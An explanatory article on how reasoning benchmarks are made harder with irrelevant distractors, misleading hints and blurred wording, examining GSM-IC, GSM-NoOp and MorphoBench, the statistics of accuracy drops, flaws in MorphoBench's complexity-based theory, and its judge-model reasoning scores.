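# Making reasoning benchmarks harder with misleading or degraded information, and what the falling accuracy shows

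## How a question can be made harder without changing its answer

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well language models draw conclusions from given information. The questions may come from school arithmetic, competition mathematics or university physics. A program or a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) compares each answer with the correct one. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly.

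Such a test is useful only while models get clearly different scores on it. If five models score between 96% and 98%, the remaining differences may be luck. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the highest score yet observed and differ by no more than chance would produce. Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the gap expected from chance, then converts this ratio R into exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models tie and near 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more. That count is probably too high, because the index treats a test of N questions as if it had only √N, which widens the allowance for chance. Even so, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traced 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and found that the best scores climbed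 steadily on every major one. Developers have begun to drop the older tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, or on MATH-500, a mathematics test, though a developer can have other reasons for leaving a score out.

Designers do write new, harder questions, but altering old ones has its own advantages. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes them for GSM8K, a collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems so popular that some may have ended up in models' training data. GSM8K also gives only a single score on a fixed set of questions, so researchers cannot change one feature of a question and measure the effect. Altered questions let them do this, with the originals as the control. However, Akhtar and colleagues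 found that benchmarks built from templates saturate about as much as others, and they advise designers to put substantive difficulty ahead of surface diversity. Misleading or degraded information is one way to add that difficulty. *MorphoBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) even applies it to the key steps of a model's own reasoning.

### Four versions of one problem

Take a short problem about a baker.

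| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left? |
| With a distractor | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. *The café next door sells 12 muffins.* How many rolls are left? |
| With a misleading hint | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left? *Hint: start by adding the number of trays to the number of rolls on a tray.* |
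| With an obscured cue | A baker fills 6 trays, *each with as many rolls as a spider has legs*, and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left? |

The correct answer is 38 in every row (6 × 8 = 48, and 48 − 10 = 38). The first row is the original question, and accuracy on a set of such questions is the baseline. In the other rows, the designer has added or reworded something in a way that is meant to keep the correct answer the same. The muffins are a distractor, which is information that is irrelevant to the solution and doesn't suggest how to reach it. A misleading hint suggests a wrong step or a wrong answer. A model that follows the hint in this example gets 14 instead of 48, subtracts 10 and answers 4. In the last row, the number 8 is an obscured cue, which is information that the solver needs and now has to recover.

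An altered question is valid if it is still solvable and still has the same single correct answer. Any row of the table could fail that test, including the first, because an original question may have a wrong answer key or loose wording. The wording here, for example, doesn't rule out that the baker already had other rolls in the shop. Readers normally ignore that possibility, but a badly chosen distractor can make it plausible. If "Yesterday the baker made 40 rolls and sold 31" replaced the muffins, nine rolls might be left over from yesterday, and 47 would be a defensible answer. That sentence was meant to be a hard negative, a distractor that closely resembles the question's subject without helping to answer it. The more closely a distractor resembles the subject, the greater the risk that it does affect the answer.

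Hints can fail in a different way, by adding a fact. "Remember that one tray is for display only" looks like advice, but it changes the stock. With obscured cues, the problem depends on how much is obscured. A question that gives a number only as "several rolls" has no answer, so a low score on it shows only that information is missing. Referring to a spider's legs instead keeps the question answerable, but the question may then also test knowledge of zoology.

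### Two early tests with distractors

Of the three, the distractor has been tested on school arithmetic the longest. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They used templates to insert one irrelevant sentence into each problem, producing 58,052 altered questions that they named GSM-IC. The added sentence cut the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with a worked example to reason step by step, from 95.0% to 72.4%. Accuracy was lower when the sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when it was about something unrelated, such as a person's shoe size (80.7%).

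The team checked by hand that the additions did not change the standard answers, but such a check can miss other problems. Their opening example asks for the age of a woman called Jessica, and the added sentence concerns the father of a girl called Claire. The answer is still 24, but the added sentence implies that the father was fourteen when Claire was born. A careful solver might reasonably wonder whether they had misread something.

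In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp as part of *GSM-Symbolic*. It adds clauses to math problems that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model they tested, by up to 65%, and they concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data without really understanding the mathematics.

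Much newer models have superseded those in both studies. Whether the GSM-NoOp clauses are truly irrelevant is more actively disputed, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examines that question. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of the team worked, never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so for the rerun Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 distractors in the same style and GPT-5.5 audited them. Only 117 passed as truly irrelevant. The models lost about as much accuracy on the unaudited set as in the original paper, but only 0 to 2 points on the 117, which is indistinguishable from zero. This does not prove that Apple's own clauses were ambiguous. A second auditing model accepted 36% of the distractors, against GPT-5.5's 12%, and 117 questions are too few to exclude a real drop of a point or two. But the drop disappeared whichever auditor did the filtering, so it is risky to draw conclusions from a GSM-NoOp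 score before someone has inspected the clauses.

### Measuring the drop

The accuracy drop is original accuracy minus altered accuracy, in percentage points. For the step-by-step prompt in GSM-IC, it is 95.0 − 72.4 = 22.6 points. Dividing by the original accuracy gives the relative drop, 22.6 / 95.0, or about 24%. The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. When Shi and colleagues left out the worked example and only told the same model to think step by step, its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 29.0%, which is a smaller drop in points (15) but a larger relative drop (34%).

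An accuracy curve plots accuracy against the amount or severity of the alteration, such as 0, 1, 10 or 100 irrelevant sentences. The baseline is the accuracy with no alteration, and the drop at any later point is the baseline minus the accuracy at that point. A benchmark with one altered version per question gives only two points on the curve, which is too few to tell whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

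All these figures depend partly on luck, since another set of equally suitable questions would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger, unseen pool. The standard error of an accuracy p on N questions, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is then

√(p(1 − p) / N).

For an accuracy of 45% on 476 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Dividing by 476 gives 0.00052, and the square root of that is 0.0228, or about 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of roughly ±4.5 points. This closely matches a result in MorphoBench, where OpenAI's o3 scored 45.59% ± 4.47 on the 476 questions with images.

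The formula assumes independent questions, but the questions in altered sets are often related. Shi and colleagues computed their scores on 4,000 of the GSM-IC questions, all made from the same 100 problems. The standard error of the 72.4% is 0.7 points if all 4,000 questions are treated as independent, and 4.5 points if only the 100 original problems are. The right figure is somewhere between. Miller provides a correction for related questions, which tripled the standard error on one reading test.

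Comparing two accuracies adds their uncertainties together, unless both were measured on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two candidates, one who scores 50% on this year's school exam and another who scores 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may simply have been easier, so the same ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that the second candidate is better if both had taken the same exam. The same reasoning applies when comparing one model's accuracy on two versions of a question.

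Suppose a model gets 45% of 476 original questions right and 40% of 476 altered ones. If the altered questions derive from a different set of originals, the two standard errors combine to about 3.2 points, and the drop is 5 ± 6.3 points, so there may be no real drop. If both versions use the same 476 questions, most results will be the same in both and cancel. Say that 40 questions go from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, a net loss of 24 questions, or 5.0 points. Only the 56 that changed contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error is then √((56/476 − 0.05²) / 476), about 1.6 points, and the drop is 5.0 ± 3.0 points, which is clearly real. In Miller's general formula, the variance of a paired difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so the more the two sets of results move together, the smaller the error.

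Models also give different answers to the same question across runs, and averaging several runs removes much of that noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that a gap between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging the answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

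In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) tested several kinds of added text on GSM8K, but their comparisons were unpaired because they drew a fresh random sample of 56 questions for each experiment. Each question is worth 1.79 points, and for a model that gets about 90% right, the margin of error on a drop is around ±11 points. Many of the reported changes amount to one, two or three questions and mean very little. GPT-4o's fall of 62.5 points, after they filled up to 90% of the model's available input with unrelated documents, is well outside that margin.

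Besides the GSM-NoOp clauses, *GSM-Symbolic* tested GSM8K questions with new names and numbers, and reported lower accuracy across its 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models with a method that accounts for the 50 variants of each question being related, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect harder arithmetic. They did not examine the GSM-NoOp clauses.

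### What a drop might mean

A drop can be well outside the margin of error, on perfectly valid questions, and still leave the main issue open. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, separate outright failure at a task from performance that looks adequate and turns out to be unstable. An accuracy drop is instability by definition, and the dispute is over its cause. Perhaps the model cannot carry out the reasoning once it also has to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Or perhaps it was never reasoning in the first place, and its original score rested on a shortcut: a surface pattern or remembered association that yields the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. Mirzadeh and colleagues lean towards the second view, and their definition of logical reasoning fits it, since it requires logical steps towards a *novel* goal and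 so excludes the replay of familiar procedures. (Reasonable trust in whatever the prompt contains, and flaws in the altered questions, are further candidates.)

In the baker example, the score alone can't show whether a model used a shortcut. A model that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts whatever follows would answer 38 to the original question and 26 once the twelve muffins are added. But a model that worked out the original properly could also answer 26 if it lost track of which goods belonged to whom in the longer text.

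## Misleading hints at key reasoning steps: MorphoBench

A record of a model's steps can sometimes show where its solution went wrong, which a score can't. In MorphoBench, Wang and colleagues use such records to decide how to alter a question. They take a written solution, pick out the statements it depends on, and write hints about those statements. The hints make the question easier if they are accurate and harder if they are misleading. The question itself and its correct answer stay the same. They released a preprint in October 2025 and published a revised version, with newer models and a fuller theory, in July 2026.

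### From a solution to a set of hints

Wang and colleagues took 120 of the original questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields, and 100 from MME-Reasoning, which tests reasoning about images. They also collected olympiad problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and generated other questions from templates, using simulation software to work out the answers. Experts reviewed every question at least twice. The set in the preprint has 1,307 questions: 552 in mathematics, 250 in the natural sciences, 220 in engineering, 91 in the social sciences and 194 in other subjects.

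The subject counts in the published version add up to 1,547, although the stated total is still 1,307. The stated total is probably right, because Gemini-3-Pro's published score of 49.35% matches 645 correct answers out of 1,307, and no whole number out of 1,547 rounds to it. The scores of four other models also fit 1,307 but not 1,547, so the mistake is more likely in the subject counts than in the accuracies.

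Wang and colleagues build the hints from a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes as it works through a question. They use a language model and some simple rules to turn the trace into a proof graph, a diagram in which an arrow joins two statements if one supports the other. A statement may be a given condition, a construction, an observation, a lemma or the final goal. Each statement includes a reference to the part of the trace it came from, so that a person can check it. In the proof graph of the baker problem, "6 trays of 8 rolls" would lead to "48 rolls baked", which together with "10 rolls sold" would lead to "38 rolls left".

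The next stage selects the most important statements and rewrites them as hints, in tiers that run from vague to specific, so a solver who sees more tiers has less left to work out. For the baker, an early tier might be "Think about how many rolls there were before any sales", a later one "Multiply the number of trays by the number of rolls on each", and the last "The baker made 48 rolls". Filters keep the hints short and remove any that would give away the final answer.

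For the hard setting, the procedure produces plausible but misleading hints about the same key statements. The advice to start by adding trays to rolls is one such hint, since the whole solution depends on getting 48 at that point. The set of questions with helpful hints is called Lite, and the set with misleading hints is called Complex. Domain experts reviewed the altered questions and, according to Wang and colleagues, reached a strong consensus that they were unambiguous and compatible with the original answers. The published account doesn't include how many questions the experts rejected or how often they disagreed.

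MorphoBench adapts its questions to only one model. Wang and colleagues based the edits on the responses of OpenAI's o3 and then gave every model the same altered questions. The hints therefore concern steps that were important in o3's reasoning but may not be important in another model's. o3 also answered fewer than half of the original questions correctly, so even in the Lite set, a hint that restates a step from one of its wrong solutions could mislead a solver.

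### Difficulty as a search

To explain why misleading hints should make a question harder, Wang and colleagues treat problem-solving as a search through the proof graph, from the question to the verified answer. Each step has a cost, which represents how hard it is for the model to get from one statement to the next with nothing in between. The cost of a route π through the statements v₀, v₁, …, vₖ is the sum over its steps:

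Cost(π) = c(v₀, v₁) + c(v₁, v₂) + … + c(vₖ₋₁, vₖ).

The difficulty of the question, L(Q), is the expected cost over all the routes that reach the correct answer. Each route counts in proportion to P(π | Q), the probability that the model takes it:

L(Q) = Σ P(π | Q) × Cost(π).

Suppose a question has two valid routes. One has three easy steps with a difficulty of 2 each, for a total of 6, and the other is a single leap with a difficulty of 20. If the model takes the easy route 70% of the time, L(Q) is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.2. A helpful hint that always steers the model to the easy route lowers L(Q) to 6.

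The formula works less well for misleading hints because it includes only routes that reach the right answer. Suppose a hint leads the model off the valid routes half the time and otherwise changes nothing. The probabilities of the two valid routes fall to 0.35 and 0.15, and L(Q) falls to 5.1, as if the question had become easier. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 only returns L(Q) to its original value of 10.2. Describing the harm done by a misleading hint therefore requires something besides L(Q), and Wang and colleagues offer two further ideas, an information gap and an argument about dead ends.

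### The information gap

The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(A | Q) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs the answer A from the question Q. If Q′ is the question with a hint attached, Wang and colleagues define the information gap as

ΔI = K(A | Q′) − K(A | Q).

A hint with a gap of zero or less counts as helpful or redundant, and one with a positive gap counts as misleading or irrelevant. A positive gap is meant to show that the hint puts more distance between the question and its answer.

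Kolmogorov complexity doesn't behave this way, because a program can ignore the hint. The shortest program that gets from the original question to the answer will also solve the altered question if we add an instruction to delete the hint first. That instruction is the same length whatever the hint contains, so ΔI is never more than a small constant, however long or misleading the hint is. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) uses a program that ignores its extra input to prove the closely related result that additional information can't raise a string's complexity by more than a constant.

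A triangle inequality leads to the same conclusion. According to Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, going from one object to another by way of a third is never shorter than the direct route by more than a constant. Applied to the two versions of a question, this gives

K(A | Q′) ≤ K(Q | Q′) + K(A | Q) + constant,

so the gap is at most K(Q | Q′) plus a constant. K(Q | Q′) is the length of the shortest program that recovers the original question from the altered one. In MorphoBench's printed examples the hints follow the question as a bulleted list, so the program only has to cut the text at the first bullet. Even if nothing marked the end of the question, the program would need only the position of the cut, which takes about 11 bits in a text of 2,000 characters.

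Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to difficulty in other ways too. Shen notes that the definition puts no limit on computing time, so a program can count as short even if it would run for a billion years. A program can also just print the answer, so the complexity can't exceed the answer's length by more than a constant. "38" takes 16 bits in ordinary text encoding, whether it answers a question about bread rolls or an olympiad problem. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody could use ΔI to score the difficulty of real questions.

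A measure based on a particular model would avoid these problems, but it would only express accuracy on another scale, so it would describe the harm a hint does without explaining it. For example, if a hint reduces a model's chance of giving the right answer from 1/2 to 1/4, −log₂ of that chance rises from 1 bit to 2.

### Dead ends

In the second, more concrete idea, Wang and colleagues imagine a proof graph with a single correct path. A misleading hint adds m dead ends to the graph, which are branches that look plausible but never reach the answer. They try to derive the number of dead ends from the information gap, ΔI. They argue that encoding a random string of ΔI bits in the arrangement of the dead ends requires at least about ΔI dead ends, because m dead ends allow at most 2^m arrangements.

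This count is too low. A single dead end can branch off at any of the path's k steps, which already gives k arrangements, not two. The larger problem is that ΔI changes meaning. In the counting argument it is the length of a random string that someone has chosen to encode, but in the definition it is a change in the complexity of the answer, which is at most a constant. The lower bound on m is ΔI minus another constant, so the bound doesn't guarantee even one dead end.

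The rest of the argument doesn't need the information gap. Let sᵢ be the number of dead ends at step i. The model then has 1 + sᵢ branches to choose from, of which one is correct. Wang and colleagues assume that the model can't reliably tell them apart, so that it picks the correct branch with a probability of at most 1/(1 + sᵢ). To succeed in one try it has to choose correctly at every step, and the probabilities multiply:

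P(success in one try) ≤ 1/(1 + s₀) × 1/(1 + s₁) × … × 1/(1 + sₖ₋₁) ≤ 1/(1 + m).

The second inequality holds because (1 + a)(1 + b) is never less than 1 + a + b when a and b are zero or more. With T independent tries, the probability that all of them fail is at least

(1 − 1/(1 + m))^T.

Four dead ends at one step leave at most a 1/5 chance of success. Spreading them over four steps, one at each, lowers that limit to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The probability that three tries all fail is at least (4/5)³, or 51%, in the first case and at least (15/16)³, or 82%, in the second. Misleading a solver a little at several steps should therefore reduce its chance of success more than offering many bad options at a single step.

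The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the model can't tell good branches from bad. A model that picked the correct branch 95% of the time at each of the four steps would succeed 81% of the time, not 6%. A test with misleading hints should measure whether models can recognise a bad branch, so a theory that assumes they can't does not predict the result.

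The formula for several tries also assumes that the model notices when it has reached a dead end and starts again. With a misleading hint, there is often no sign of a dead end. A solver who adds 6 and 8 in the baker problem gets an ordinary-looking answer of 4 and has no obvious reason to go back.

### Poor advice and false statements

Misleading hints can place very different demands on a solver. Wang and colleagues illustrate one with a problem about n × n matrices whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The task is to find the largest possible value of the product of the column minimums multiplied by the sum of the row maximums.

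The misleading hint is to treat all the entries as equal. Each entry is then 1/n². The column minima multiply to 1/n^(2n), the row maxima add up to n × 1/n² = 1/n, and the value is

1/n^(2n+1).

This is a natural guess, since the product of the column minima is indeed largest when all the entries are equal. But the sum of the row maxima depends only on the largest number in each row, so it pays to make one column bigger than the others. Let every entry in that column be a and every other entry be b. The entries add up to 1 if na + n(n − 1)b = 1, and the value is a × b^(n−1) × na, or n a² b^(n−1). This is greatest when a = 2b, which gives b = 1/(n(n + 1)) and a value of

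4 / (nⁿ (n + 1)^(n+1)),

which is the true maximum. For n = 2, equal entries give 1/32. A matrix with 1/3 in both cells of one column and 1/6 in both cells of the other has column minima that multiply to 1/18 and row maxima that add up to 2/3, so its value is 1/27, about 19% higher.

The hint here is bad advice, but it doesn't change the problem. A solver who doubts it can try one unequal matrix and see that the value goes up. Some of the other examples, already in Wang and colleagues' preprint, are false statements.

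| Question | Misleading hint | How a solver could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest value of the matrix expression | Treat all entries as equal | Try an unequal matrix |
| Choose the left view of an object, given its front and top views | The left view is always a mirror image of the front view | Think of an object for which this is false |
| Work out the hemisphere from a photograph of the moon on December 21 | This is the shortest day in the north, so the photographer must be there | Notice that the south also has a December 21 |
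| Say where the botanical garden in a photograph is | It is in a city known for the Eiffel Tower | Recognise the garden and disbelieve the text |

The hint about the garden is the most troublesome because it is a specific claim about what the picture shows, apparently from the person asking the question, who might well know. A solver who doesn't recognise the garden can't tell that the claim is false, and could sensibly answer "Paris". One who does recognise it must decide whether to believe the photograph or the text. The original answer is still correct only if solvers are free to disregard part of the question.

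A geometry example has a similar flaw. Two circles touch at a point K, and the hint is to assume that they are not homothetic about K, meaning that neither is a scaled copy of the other with K as the centre of scaling. Touching circles are always homothetic about the point where they meet, so the assumption contradicts the problem. The question also asks for a proof, but MorphoBench grades final answers, so it is unclear what a judge model would compare.

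In the moon example, the altered question as printed omits the sentence that places the photograph just before sunset. That sentence matters because the same crescent can appear in one hemisphere at sunset and in the other at sunrise. Perhaps Wang and colleagues shortened the question only for the illustration, but if models saw it in that form, some of their errors would be due to missing information rather than the hints. The published results also don't separate bad advice from false statements, so they can't show how much each contributes to the drop in accuracy.

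### Accuracy with helpful and misleading hints

Wang and colleagues report results for seven models in the main text of the published version and for two more, Claude-Opus-4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B, in an appendix. Accuracies are percentages, and drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Helpful hints (Lite) | Original | Misleading hints (Complex) | Drop from original to Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
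| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 55.84 | 51.87 | 45.83 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.28 | 50.77 | 40.11 | 10.66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 51.26 | 49.35 | 42.96 | 6.39 |
| o3 | 46.06 | 42.16 | 33.32 | 8.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.87 | 39.48 | 37.49 | 1.99 |
| o4-mini | 42.69 | 39.33 | 31.37 | 7.96 |
| Grok-4 | 41.87 | 37.73 | 31.34 | 6.39 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.67 | 36.11 | 30.72 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.61 | 23.81 | 19.18 | 4.63 |

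Every model did better with helpful hints (the Lite set) and worse with misleading ones (the Complex set). GPT-5.1 lost the most from misleading hints, going from slightly ahead of Gemini-3-Pro on the original questions to almost three points behind. Wang and colleagues describe Claude-Opus-4.6 as on a par with GPT-5.1. That is fair for the Lite and original sets, where the two were about a point apart, but on the Complex set Claude-Opus-4.6 was 5.7 points ahead.

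The Lite set is a partial control because its questions also have extra text at the end. Accuracy on it went up, so the drop on the Complex set isn't simply a reaction to longer questions. A better control would be hints that are true but useless. The results show that misleading hints lower accuracy, but without a comparison to misleading hints about unimportant steps, they don't show whether targeting the key steps matters.

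The helpful hints added 1.9 to 5.4 points, which is surprisingly little for advice about the most important parts of a solution. Many of the questions may have been so hard for these models that a short hint made no difference. The hints may also have been too vague, or some may have come from wrong solutions.

The three largest drops were all in OpenAI models, as one would expect if hints based on o3's reasoning worked best against o3 and related models. The earlier results in Wang and colleagues' preprint fit this explanation less well, because Anthropic's Claude 4 lost 8.3 points, more than either GPT-5 or o4-mini.

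The precision of these drops is harder to judge. The published accuracies have no margins of error, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* that every result comes from a single run. The preprint does give margins, including 35.85% ± 1.84 for o3 on the Complex set. The usual formula for a 95% margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), gives 1.84 points at that accuracy if N is 2,614, exactly twice the 1,307 original questions. The published scores fit the same total, since Gemini-3-Pro's 42.96% is 1,123 correct answers out of 2,614. Each original question therefore seems to have two altered versions in each set, perhaps one for each of the two hints in every printed example.

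As in GSM-IC, the altered questions are related, so the true margin on o3's score could be as wide as ±2.6 points if o3 always got both versions of a question right or both wrong. On that cautious assumption, and without pairing the altered questions with their originals, the margin on a drop is at most about ±3.8 points. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 2.0-point drop could be due to chance, but the other eight drops are larger than the margin. A paired analysis would give narrower margins and might show that Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop is also real.

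The accuracies also allow a rough check of the dead-end argument. If a single dead end looked just as good as the correct step, a model with one try should lose at least half of its successes. GPT-5.1 and o3, which lost the largest share, still had 79% of their original accuracy on the Complex set, and Gemini-2.5-Pro had 95%. Either the models could usually tell that the hint was bad, or they followed it for a while and then turned back, and accuracy alone can't show which. In the theory, turning back raises the upper limit on success with one dead end from 50% with one try to 75% with two and 87.5% with three.

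### How stable are the results?

Five models appear in both the preprint and the published version, and their accuracies on the original questions changed by up to 12 points.

| Model | Original accuracy, preprint | Original accuracy, published | Drop, preprint | Drop, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35.65 | 36.11 | 3.94 | 5.39 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.66 | 39.48 | 2.33 | 1.99 |
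| Grok-4 | 25.99 | 37.73 | 2.20 | 6.39 |
| o3 | 45.52 | 42.16 | 9.67 | 8.84 |
| o4-mini | 37.72 | 39.33 | 7.15 | 7.96 |

The drops in accuracy changed by less than a point between the two rounds of testing for o3, o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro, even though Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on the original questions rose by almost five points and o3's fell by more than three. This makes sense if whatever changed between rounds affected the original and altered questions about equally. For the published version, Wang and colleagues gave each model the largest reasoning budget available, which might explain why the Gemini models and Grok-4 improved, but not why o3 got worse.

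Grok-4 is the exception, as its drop almost tripled and its original accuracy rose by nearly 12 points. The earlier figures may have been unreliable, because the preprint gives Grok-4's overall accuracy as 25.99% in one place and 29.55% in another. It also reports that Grok-4 answered 49% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 2% of those in the "other" category, which looks more like a technical failure than a lack of ability.

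Conclusions about which model is more robust need particular care. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues noted that GPT-5 lost less accuracy than o3 when the questions became harder, and concluded that its analytical abilities were more stable. But on the Complex set the two drops differed by only 2.0 points, less than the likely margin of error on either drop. In the published results, GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, lost more accuracy than any other model.

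### Grading the reasoning

A final answer shows little about how a model reached it, so Wang and colleagues also grade the reasoning. Their judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, divides each trace into steps and compares every step with the one before, checking for gaps, contradictions and missing justifications. It then scores the whole trace from 0 to 100 on completeness (whether it covers the essential steps) and on logical coherence (whether it is consistent throughout).

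For questions with hints, the judge model also gives a hint alignment score from 0 to 100. It labels each step as aligned with the hints, deviating from them or neutral. If a step deviates, the judge model notes whether the deviation was justified.

| Model | Completeness, original → Complex | Coherence, original → Complex | Hint alignment, Lite → Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.74 → 73.58 | 83.10 → 78.96 | 90.12 → 69.72 |
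| o3 | 73.20 → 73.86 | 75.94 → 77.05 | 88.30 → 69.21 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 71.86 → not reported | 74.72 → not reported | 89.20 → 69.11 |
| Grok-4 | 70.87 → 64.96 | 73.55 → 66.80 | 78.46 → 56.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.29 → 58.00 | 70.13 → 66.16 | 88.72 → 68.87 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.86 → 57.56 | 67.03 → 64.57 | 86.73 → 67.74 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.69 → 58.32 | 66.73 → 65.03 | 86.48 → 60.48 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 59.25 → 62.86 | 62.71 → 66.01 | 80.43 → 57.11 |
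| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.36 → not reported | 37.51 → not reported | 60.99 → 50.85 |

Reasoning scores are only loosely related to accuracy, and the two sometimes move in opposite directions. On the original questions, o4-mini had the best reasoning scores but only 39% accuracy, while Gemini-3-Pro had 49% accuracy and some of the worst reasoning scores. Misleading hints lowered both accuracy and reasoning scores for most models. But o3's accuracy fell by 8.8 points and Gemini-3-Pro's by 6.4, while their reasoning scores rose.

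Part of the explanation may be that comparing neighbouring steps is a poor way to catch a false premise. If a model accepts that the botanical garden is in a city with an Eiffel Tower and concludes that the city is Paris, every step follows from the last, even though the answer is wrong. A trace also contains only the reasoning that the model outputs, so a model that writes out its reasoning in full has an advantage over one that gives a short summary.

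The judge model may have biased the reasoning scores. Wang and colleagues chose o3-mini because a judge model can be biased towards its own answers, and o3-mini wasn't among the models they were testing. But the two models with the highest reasoning scores, o4-mini and o3, are closely related to it and come from the same company. A second judge model from another developer would help to show whether their reasoning really was better.

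In a case study, Wang and colleagues show how the judge model graded two answers about hidden circuits. Claude-Opus-4.6 received full marks for two of its five steps, zero for the other three, and final scores of 60 out of 100 for both completeness and coherence. Qwen3-VL-32B received one mark out of a possible eight for its four steps, and final scores of 30 and 40. The final scores are not averages of the step marks, and the published formulas leave the conversion to the judge model. The two answers also have different question numbers, so they don't show how the models compare on the same problem.

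Hint alignment is even harder to interpret. All nine models had lower alignment scores on the Complex set than on the Lite set, and the seven in the main results lost between 19 and 26 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can partly recognise misleading hints and depart from them. In the appendix, however, they present Claude-Opus-4.6's 20-point fall as showing that the score can be used to diagnose over-reliance on bad guidance. The fall alone can't support both readings. They warn that a higher score isn't always better, since the score measures agreement with the hints whether or not the hints are true.

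The first interpretation is more natural, but it lacks a baseline. Helpful hints describe steps in a solution, so a model that solved the problem without reading them would probably take many of the same steps and get a high alignment score. Misleading hints describe steps that a competent solver would avoid, so alignment would be lower on the Complex set even if models ignored all the hints. To measure the hints' influence, one could take the traces that the models wrote for the original questions, which had no hints, and score them against both sets of hints. Any alignment above that baseline would be due to the hints.

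A score of 69 also does not mean that a model followed 69% of the misleading hints, because neutral steps and justified departures affect the score too, in proportions that only the judge model determines. If the score did measure how far models were misled, models with higher alignment on the Complex set should lose more accuracy. The nine models show a weak tendency in that direction, with a correlation of about 0.53, but with so few models this could easily be chance. Grok-4 and Gemini-3-Pro both scored more than ten points lower on alignment than Gemini-2.5-Flash, yet lost more accuracy.

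## Blurring or removing needed information

In MorphoBench's second method, Wang and colleagues rewrite the original question, which misleading hints leave unchanged, so that details the solver needs are harder to make out. They apply this method to the 476 questions that come with an image, such as a diagram or a photograph.

A model first receives a question with its correct answer and lists the elements of the image that it identifies as essential, such as symbols, numbers, geometric labels or regions. The procedure then makes the words that refer to those elements vaguer, by loosening the description or partly masking a key term. Wang and colleagues intend the altered questions to remain solvable, but only for a model that examines the image closely instead of answering from familiar words. As with the hints, o3's responses guided the edits, and every model got the same altered questions.

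Showing the model the answer helps it pick out what matters, but the new wording may then reveal part of the answer.

### Seven published examples

| Subject | Original wording | Altered wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of an element | "these spectral lines" | "the emission pattern shown" | Near-synonym |
| Family trees | Dominant allele; carriers | Allele that shows its effect with a single copy; heterozygous | Terms replaced by definitions or synonyms |
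| Stars | Crossing the observer's meridian | Aligned with the observer's local north-south great circle | Term replaced by its definition |
| Crescent moon | Right before sunset on December 21 (Winter Solstice) | As daylight fades around the December solstice | Slightly looser, but nothing essential lost |
| Garden | "botanical garden" | "university-affiliated green space" | One detail lost, another added |
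| Two circles | Externally tangent at K | One meets the other externally at K | One condition slightly weaker |
| Views of a solid | Front, top and left views | Two projections, and the view from the remaining direction | Needed direction lost |

The first three barely degrade the information. A student who has forgotten what "dominant" or "meridian" means would find the altered versions easier, because they include the definition. The altered star question also lists the labels of the four stars, which the original gives only in the figure.

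In the moon question, fading daylight still shows that the photograph was taken in the evening. The new wording may even be fairer. The question asks for the hemisphere, and the original phrase could nudge a solver towards "Northern" because December 21 is the winter solstice only in the northern hemisphere.

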